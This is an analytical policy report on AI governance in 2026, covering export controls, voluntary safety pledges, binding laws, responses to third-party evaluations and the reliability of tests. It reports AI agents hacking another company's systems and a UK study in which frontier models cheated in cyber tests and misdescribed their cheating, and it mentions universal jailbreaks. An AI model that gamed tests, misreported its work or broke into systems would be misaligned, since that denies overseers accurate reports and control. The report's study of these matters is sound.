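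China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. They would restrict exports of designs for AI chips with stacked parts, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Stacking is one way to get more performance out of older manufacturing methods, so China may think it has know-how here worth protecting.

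It is hard to call the revision simple retaliation. China's commerce ministry describes it as routine and says it does not target any country, though a Chinese professor told Global Times that some countries were restricting China's research while forcing it to hand over technology. The ministry also cited the danger of AI that can write and change malicious software by itself. American officials share this concern, and such controls could slow the spread of dangerous models. But the revision exempts open-source technology, so it does not cover the models that spread most easily.

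### Would China have done this anyway?

Supporters of the controls reply that China was pursuing self-reliance long before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and in 2015 it set a target of making 70% of core components and materials at home within a decade. Since then it has expanded fastest in older, simpler chips, most of which Washington has not restricted. CSIS reports that Chinese capacity for these chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and is now about half the global total. China replaced imports of these chips on a large scale without an American ban, though Chinese buyers switched partly because they feared future controls.

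The reply is weaker for the years after 2019, because American controls had already begun. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes how the first Trump administration added Huawei and other companies to the Entity List. *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes Huawei's listing as the moment when many Chinese technology companies first realized they could lose access to a chip overnight. So although Beijing already wanted self-reliance, American controls probably persuaded private companies to want it too.

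A stronger reply is that limits on chipmaking machines can slow Chinese chipmakers even if limits on chips encourage them. In the table's invented example, China starts with 100 units of AI chips a year without controls and 40 with them.

| Supply of AI chips in China | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls, 50% growth a year | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 |
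| Limits on chips only, 100% growth | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| Limits on chips and machines, 60% growth | 40 | 64 | 102 | 164 | 262 |

With limits on chips alone, China has fewer chips than it would without controls for the first three years, and more from the fourth. If limits on chipmaking machines hold growth to 60%, China takes about 14 years to overtake the path without controls. So someone who expects the decisive advances in AI within two years could accept everything Huang says about Chinese growth and still support the controls.

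The opponents' argument also applies to chipmaking machines, since a ban on foreign ones gives Chinese toolmakers a home market. But ASML needed decades and a worldwide network of specialised suppliers to build its best machines, so Chinese toolmakers will probably take longer to catch up than Huawei's chip designers. The evidence so far suggests that the controls increased demand for Chinese chips, as opponents argue, but that supply is what holds Chinese chipmakers back, as supporters argue.

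### Data that would separate the two accounts

The most useful missing figure is Chinese factories' quarterly output of working AI chips, adjusted for performance and excluding foreign dies and memory. If output rose soon after Washington tightened limits on chips and slowed when it relaxed them, that would support opponents of the controls. If output instead followed deliveries of chipmaking machines, that would support defenders of the controls.

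Data on Huawei's orders before and after Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025 would also help. If Huawei lost orders when the H20 came back, access to American chips holds back their Chinese rivals. If Huawei sold everything it could make in both periods, the ban had little effect on its sales that year, though it may have made investors more willing to pay for new factories.

It would be useful to know what Chinese developers would buy if neither government interfered, but for now Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips makes that impossible to tell. DeepSeek's software now runs on both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, so the company could switch back to Nvidia fairly cheaply. If it kept buying Huawei's Ascend chips when Nvidia's offered the same performance at a similar price, Nvidia would have lost that customer for good.

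## The case that only binding law can restrain competing companies

Supporters of binding law think AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, so promises to test will break down. A company may keep its promise while testing does little harm to its business, but once testing drives customers away, rivals that break the same promise gain an advantage. A law with penalties applies the same rule to every company. Alex Pascal, who heads the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself can reduce the risks (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

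### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September. The companies agreed, among other things, to have internal and external testers attack their models before release, share information about dangers, protect unreleased models from theft, and publish what their models could and could not do.

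The July promises applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. A company behind the leaders could therefore release any model up to their level without breaking its promises. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each promise. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting models from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero.

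Those results fit the argument that companies neglect expensive promises, since good security costs a lot and customers rarely notice it. But a company with excellent security would also score zero if it published nothing about its defences, and it has good reason to keep them secret from thieves. The study is better evidence that outsiders could not check the promises than that companies broke them.

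The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first, among them China's Zhipu AI, and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it what level of risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

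By the end of 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI models, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, or 60% of the signatories. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished it six months late. No government penalised the companies that published nothing.

Publishing a safety framework is easier than following it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a report on the model's safety tests. Sixty British legislators later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google denied it. The commitments were worded loosely enough that both sides had a case. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is harder to keep, and Anthropic weakened that promise in its own framework in February 2026.

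OpenAI had signed both sets of commitments before its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the hack. According to company emails, executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If the report is right, this is the kind of failure supporters of binding law predict.

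### Four steps and no penalty

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the one-page text. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build their own models, did not sign, although they attended the lunch where the others agreed to it.

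The accord asks each company to take four steps:

- set up controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems;
- give an internal team enough authority to oversee those controls;
- hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work;
- have a committee of its board review what the internal and external auditors find.

The accord set no deadlines or penalties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other. That would be difficult, because under the accord the auditor's findings go to the company's own board and not to its rivals.

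Companies can sometimes face legal consequences for breaking their promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, which might include a company that announced an audit and never held one. But Duball notes that Trump left the commission off the list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

The companies accepted the first deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the month, each is supposed to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to hold its first board review by then, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors will arrive up to a month before there are standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in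 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. Companies do sometimes hold back without a legal order. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. But it was under unusual pressure because of the Hugging Face hack, so its decision is weak evidence of what a company would do without outside scrutiny or when a rival was about to overtake it.

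### What the law already requires

Three laws now set duties for companies that build the most capable models, although New York's has not yet taken effect.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers of models on the EU market that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Those above the same two thresholds as California's |
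| Testing and disclosure | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a summary of risk assessments with each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
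| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's law goes furthest, because it requires developers to test their models and reduce the risks, while the American laws mostly require disclosure. The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that spells out the details. Companies that sign it must write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each new model and usually bring in outside evaluators. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

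Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the code, a company may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it writes itself. The Commission can challenge that judgement, which no government could do under the Seoul commitments.

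California's SB 53 takes a lighter approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The law mainly makes a company's own framework legally binding, but the company can weaken that framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

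That makes the wording of each framework important, because a company that writes vague rules for itself is harder to prosecute for breaking them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that its wording had been ambiguous.

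SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. When developers lose control of a model, the law generally requires a report only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that points to catastrophic risk. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers could fall outside both categories. Ziosi argues that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

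None of the three laws appears to have led to a fine so far. The European Commission has had the power to impose fines for only four months, and New York cannot fine anyone before January, but California has had that power for almost a year. OpenAI's most serious legal trouble in California is a class action brought by private plaintiffs over the Hugging Face hack. They rely mainly on the state's law against computer fraud, and argue that OpenAI is responsible even though its AI acted autonomously. Older laws may therefore restrain AI companies as much as the new ones do.

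### Is the fine large enough?

California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company covered by the law's main duties. If a month's head start is worth $100 million, a company would have to expect more than 100 such fines before waiting made financial sense. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion, so even a one-in-ten chance of that fine could outweigh the head start.

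If a court found that a company had lied about safety, the damage to its reputation could also hurt it far more than the fine. Still, the American laws are better suited to producing information than to stopping a release.

No American state has passed a binding limit on releasing AI models, so the record does not yet show whether one would work. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill with tougher safety duties than the law the state later passed. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to remove the ban and cut the top fine to $3 million.

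### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals by December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

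| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who checks models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
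| Other powers | None as strong as in the other two | A licensing system for advanced models | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for unintended actions that harm others |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to answering the argument that competing companies can't restrain themselves. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before release. The regulator could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which would let it forbid a company from handing its research over to AI entirely. A company might accept such a limit if its American rivals had to obey it too. The employees who signed the July statement said no company could arrange such a shared limit alone.

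The MONITOR Act would be a smaller change than it looks, because Hashim and colleagues describe it as in effect making the Trump administration's current approach official. OpenAI had already delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days after a government request, although Executive Order 14409 did not require a licence. The delay is evidence against the claim that only a law about AI can restrain a company, but it only weakly supports voluntary pledges, since the government had just used its export powers to take a competitor's models off the market. A statute would at least set out what companies had to do and let them challenge the government's decisions in court.

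All three proposals are unlikely to pass in their present form. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump opposes federal AI legislation and can veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Do fixed rules age too quickly?

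Opponents of binding law reply that legislators cannot keep up with AI, and the EU's experience gives them considerable support. The Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add a chapter to cover such models. The Commission first gained the power to fine the models' developers more than five years after it proposed the Act.

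The thresholds are also becoming outdated. A common estimate of training compute multiplies a model's active parameters by its training tokens, and then by six. For DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet the model was capable enough to alarm US officials. As developers learn to get more from each operation, a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models.

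Both governments anticipated this to some extent. The Commission can change its threshold without a new law, or classify a model as high-risk even if it falls below the threshold. California's technology department must review the state's definitions each year from 2027. A law that requires companies to publish and follow a framework also goes out of date more slowly than one that prescribes a specific test, because the company can update the test.

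Voluntary promises have the same problem. The 2023 commitments defined their scope by comparison with that year's models, and the Seoul commitments relied on thresholds the companies set themselves. Both the accord and two of the federal bills depend on outside auditors, but Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This makes auditing difficult whether or not it is voluntary.

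Delay is a more serious objection than outdated wording. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage, although the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. At the doubling rate the UK institute estimated for some cyber tasks, the length of task AI can complete would grow almost fivefold in that time. Ziosi calls the underlying problem an evidence dilemma, because a government that acts early may lock in bad rules and one that waits may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by collecting evidence first, which makes sense only if there is time to use it.

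### Rivals abroad

A second reply is that an American law would hold back American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Laws do reach foreign companies that want to sell in the country concerned. The EU's rules, for example, cover American and Chinese developers that put a model on the European market, and the large American companies have mostly chosen to comply. But a company can also keep its products out of a market. After Meta complained that European regulation was unpredictable, its licences for some Llama models did not let people or companies based in the EU use them. And no European or American rule applies to a model that a Chinese company trains and uses only in China.

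The strength of the objection that a law would help Chinese companies catch up depends on how long the law would delay releases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are one another's closest rivals, and a federal law would bind all three, so if each had to test for a month, none would lose ground to the other two. The UK institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. A month of testing would shrink that American lead by about a month at most, while a six-month delay could eliminate it. The objection is therefore weak against a requirement to test before release but strong against a long pause that China did not join.

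China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment before offering many AI chatbots to the public. This shows that a government can require approval before release and still have a competitive AI industry. But the authorities care mainly about political content, so the rules do not show that China would match an American safety law.

### Can a promise grow into a law?

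Supporters of voluntary commitments say these let companies and governments find out what works before it becomes law. The commitments were often meant to be temporary. The companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) intended them to last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues". The accord of 2026 suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn its four steps into law.

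Safety frameworks have already followed this path. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, in 2024 the Seoul signatories promised to write their own, and by the end of September 2025 both the EU's code and SB 53 required them. New York has since required them too, and so has Illinois, according to Ziosi. That is quick for legislation, and lawmakers had working examples to copy.

The duty to publish a framework and follow it passed into American law, but the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks were intolerable did not. If companies help to write the law as well as industry practice, they may keep the costly parts out. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER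 Act and might have made stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now.

The industry's own most ambitious idea also depends on law. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The financial authority can fine or expel brokers, and its decisions matter because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it. Without a similar requirement, an AI developer could leave the body it had joined.

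At the federal level, voluntary commitments have not yet led to binding law. When the first companies signed in 2023, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* said the administration would pursue bipartisan legislation. More than three years later, in mid-September 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. The accord came 12 days later, and Duball describes it as a stopgap for the legislation that Congress had failed to pass.

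## Do companies act on what outside testers find?

The White House accord and most of the proposed laws rely on outsiders to find faults in AI models, but this improves safety only if someone acts on the findings. OpenAI's repairs in 2025 show that companies sometimes do. The best evidence on how often they do comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published on 18 November 2026 through the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard.

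### From 1,120 findings to 179

Casper's team collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Many findings require no action, so the team narrowed the list in two steps.

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
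| Adverse findings from tests of an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Those that also met criteria for significant risk, which the team had set in advance | 179 |
| Those with no specific, proportionate and public response from the company | 154 |

The team used the developers' own safety frameworks to judge what might be a credible hazard. This makes the findings harder for a company to dismiss, because it has already said it takes such dangers seriously. But it also leaves room for judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares the leading companies, reports that their frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds.

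A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on who could use it. The company also had to document the change publicly and attribute it explicitly. Of the 179 findings, 25 had a response that met these criteria and was proportionate to the risk, while 154 (86.0%) did not.

Governments also did little. The Belfer Center team found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), only one of which involved binding action. This is less surprising than the figure for companies, because few governments had the power to act. Even the European Commission could not fine developers until August 2026, the last month the study covers. Legislators can cite test results in letters, as Khanna did with Kimi K3, but such letters are not binding.

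### Repairs that leave no public trace

A company may fix a fault without saying so, perhaps to avoid telling attackers where the weakness was or giving a plaintiff's lawyer a written admission. It may also retrain a model on hundreds of reported problems at once and be unable or unwilling to say which tester prompted which improvement. A company that wrote only that outside testing had "informed" its safeguards would not have met the study's definition, even if the testing had made them much better.

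The result therefore depends heavily on how often companies give public credit for the fixes they make. The table shows how many of the 179 findings companies would have fixed under different assumptions, if all 25 documented responses worked.

| Share of repairs that companies document and credit | Findings fixed | Share of the 179 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 14% |
| Half | 50 | 28% |
| One in four | 100 | 56% |
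| One in seven | 175 | 98% |

Nobody has published a good estimate of what share of outside testers' findings companies fix, so the study is consistent with companies ignoring most findings or fixing nearly all of them.

The study also misses anything a tester told only the company, because it starts from published reports. The AI Security Institute says it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. Companies may be most responsive to these private reports, since they agreed to the tests and gave the testers special access. If so, the study understates how responsive companies are. But secrecy can also hide findings that a company ignored, and a tester that depends on the company's goodwill has a reason not to complain.

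The 86% figure also combines testers with very different relationships to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute non-public details of their safeguards, while a university team may test only the version that customers use and never speak to the developer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous. A company might reasonably give such results less weight. The average could hide a high response rate to government testers and a very low one to everybody else.

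Timing also makes the companies look somewhat worse. If a report came out in August 2026, the developer had less than four months to respond before the study appeared, and some fixes take longer.

The count of 25 documented responses may also overstate how much companies fixed, because some of the responses may have achieved little or not lasted. The definition requires a company to document a mitigation, but not to let anyone confirm that it works, and a mitigation can stop working when the model changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for more rigorous outside assessment, notes that companies frequently update their systems without giving third parties access to reassess the risks.

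The paper concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to such findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. This doesn't mean that companies do nothing, but the lack of public evidence still matters for the race, because a secret fix protects users without reassuring rivals.

### Dozens of vulnerabilities, and how many fixed?

The British government gives a more favourable picture. Beaumont (2025), writing as the UK institute's director, reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new universal jailbreaks. Beaumont writes in the heading that the institute "uncovered and helped fix critical vulnerabilities", but does not say how many of the dozens the companies fixed or how long they took.

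The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that the institute's findings strengthen the safeguards of real systems and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no figures for either. OpenAI's own account confirms some repairs, so the claim has some basis. The factsheet doesn't show whether companies fixed nearly all the problems or only the easier ones.

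Beaumont also mentions a joint exercise with the security company Gray Swan that identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. That number probably counts successful attacks, many of which would have exploited the same weakness, so adding it to the dozens would be a mistake. Counts of faults are hard to interpret, even before considering whether the faults were fixed.

The UK government is much more precise about repairs to its own computer systems. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* reported that two pilot projects using AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. The government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes 407 findings and states that departments have repaired all the critical ones. These faults were in ordinary software, not AI models, but they show that the government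 can count repairs when it owns the system.

The difference is partly technical. A programmer can close a hole in a login page and confirm that it is gone, but a repair to an AI model's safeguards usually makes attacks harder or slower without ruling out new ones. According to the UK government, the institute has bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested. Even so, it could repeat each attack after the repair and report how many still worked.

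### What other industries require after a finding

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on those industries, could make AI companies respond more consistently to evaluators' findings.

| | Access | Response | Check afterwards |
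|---|---|---|---|
| Drug factories | Government inspectors can enter | The company normally answers within 15 working days | The government can inspect again |
| Nuclear plants | Government inspectors work on site | The operator must promptly correct safety problems | Inspectors review the corrections |
| Air accidents | Investigators can examine wreckage and records | The transport secretary must answer recommendations within 90 days | Investigators rate each answer and keep track of it |
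| Company accounts | Auditors examine the books | Managers must publish serious weaknesses in financial controls | The next annual report shows whether they remain |
| Frontier AI models | Mostly what the company allows | Usually none required | Only if someone chooses to test again |

Most of the attention so far has gone to outside testers' access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that outsiders can hardly judge a developer's internal safeguards without seeing its live systems, which most have not been able to do. Companies have begun to change this. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, who will work with the company more closely than outside testers usually do. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of Sam Altman's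 September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

More access would not have solved the problem in the Belfer data, however, because the testers had already made those 179 findings. It might have made some of them more convincing, but it would also have given companies more findings to answer or ignore. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's version of outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

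The most important missing step is probably a duty to respond to findings. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether a company ignored a finding or quietly fixed it, and testers have no stated fix to check. The industry's own descriptions of outside testing don't fill this gap, because a company could accept every purpose they list and still not respond to an unwelcome finding. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body that the leading developers set up, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independence and supplement a company's expertise "where appropriate". OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists protection against blind spots as another purpose.

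The closest parallel is air accident investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot order an aircraft maker to act on its findings, just as the UK institute cannot order OpenAI to. But when the board makes a recommendation to the transport secretary, the law requires the secretary to reply in writing and either accept it, accept part of it, or refuse it and give reasons. The board publishes the exchange. A government could impose a similar duty on AI developers without having to decide which models are safe enough to release, because the developers would still decide whether to act on each recommendation.

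A critic might say that a duty to respond to testers' findings asks far too little. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on an internet forum, objects that testers let companies carry on until someone else proves that a system is dangerous. Drug makers, by contrast, cannot sell a new drug until they have answered the regulator's objections, so each day a finding goes unanswered costs them money. Making AI developers prove safety first would give them a far stronger reason to respond, but it would amount to a licensing system, and the same post stresses that evaluators admit they cannot establish that a model is safe. A duty to respond would demand less and could start much sooner.

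Companies in Britain and the United States let government testers in voluntarily, and might stop if they were expected to answer every finding in public. They could also give answers with no substance. The Future of Life Institute notes that safety frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide. In those cases, no particular person is accountable for a poor reply. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more generally that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A company could cite a long list of findings marked "closed" in advertising or in court, whether or not the repairs worked.

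American finance offers some evidence of what happens when companies must disclose a problem but don't have to fix it. Managers of public companies report each year on whether their financial controls work. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, a review of 20 years of these reports by a company that sells the data, found that 76% of the adverse reports in 2025, those saying the controls didn't work, were repeats. That share is high partly because there were fewer new cases, but many companies evidently report the same weakness year after year. The share of companies with adverse reports was 3.8% among the largest and 37.3% among the smallest. Anyone can count how many companies repeatedly report problems with their financial controls, but a similar count isn't possible for AI developers.

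An Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which is a step towards follow-up. But the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, not whether it has fixed each fault that outside testers found.

### What disclosure would settle the dispute

A public register of serious findings would answer most of the open questions. For each finding, it would need to list the date the tester reported it, the model version, the company's response, and the result of a repeat test by someone other than the company, but it would not need to describe the attack. For confidential findings, totals would be enough. The UK institute could start with the dozens of vulnerabilities it found in 2025. It could publish two numbers that would be of almost no use to an attacker: how many of the vulnerabilities OpenAI and Anthropic fixed, and how many of the original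 attacks still worked afterwards.

Public records of recommendations and the responses to them are routine in other fields. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2025) audited how America's financial markets regulator reviews company filings, and published three recommendations along with the regulator's agreement, planned corrections and estimated timetable. OpenAI has published a similar record at least once. When it released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it reported that outside reviewers had made 22 recommendations about its safety tests and that it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. Most of the recommendations were about how to run and report the tests, which are easier to publish than weaknesses in a safeguard.

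A deadline can deal with most of the security objection to publishing what testers find. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. This gives the maker time to protect its users and a strong reason to do so. AI testers could use the same rule, perhaps with a longer period for biological risks. If publishing the details of a biological risk might be unacceptable even after the deadline, the tester could publish only that the flaw was still there.

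A register would work less well for the risk of losing control of an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk and that companies do not make standardised claims about it that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. A tester can check whether a jailbreak still works on the repaired model. But if a tester reports that a model seems to be hiding its intentions, the company can retrain it until the sign disappears and in good faith record the finding as fixed, even though the model may only have learned to pass the test. For such findings, the company would have to publish its evidence along with its answer.

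Outside researchers could, without waiting for a register, repeat the tests behind the 154 findings that have no documented response. They would run them on the same companies' current models, wherever the original method is available. If most of the faults were gone, the companies would have been improving their models without giving credit, and the main thing missing would be a public record. If most of the faults remained, it would be hard to argue that companies had fixed them in private.

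## Can the tests be trusted?

Companies can repair only the faults that testers find, so it matters how much the tests miss. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a completed task as a lower bound on what a model can do. A failed task can't prove that the model lacks the ability, because the tester may have worded the task badly, stopped too early or used a weaker version than the one the company later released.

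Time limits in tests matter a lot because current models can work on a problem for days. The AI Security Institute found that raising a test's limit on computing power changed how capable models appeared, how hard a task they could solve, and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving.

Test results also depend on which version is tested, especially when testers attack a model's safeguards. The Decoder reported that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

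Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 100 clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. A 3% rate would mean 30,000 cases in a million uses, assuming people use the model much as the testers did.

### Every model cheated

A success can also mislead if the model cheated. In July 2026, UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of unprompted cheating in its cyber tests. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. It may hack, but only within set limits. The study counts as cheating any shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules.

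The institute used another AI model to read the record of each run and mark attempts to cheat. It checked this monitor against examples that people had found, but the monitor may still have missed some, so the rates are minimums. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the figures:

| Model | Share of 475 runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
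| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

That is 11% of all runs. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, and the institute thinks the rate depends heavily on how a company trains its model.

Two simple ways of detecting cheating worked badly. When testers asked the models about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. The institute therefore has people read the records behind every capability result it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. These checks are a reasonable defence of the published numbers, but they take time, which testers often lack just before a release. According to UK AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of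 GPT-5.6 Sol. NIST reports that the US centre has had the same problem and built a tool to search its old test records for cheating.

### Zero Energy

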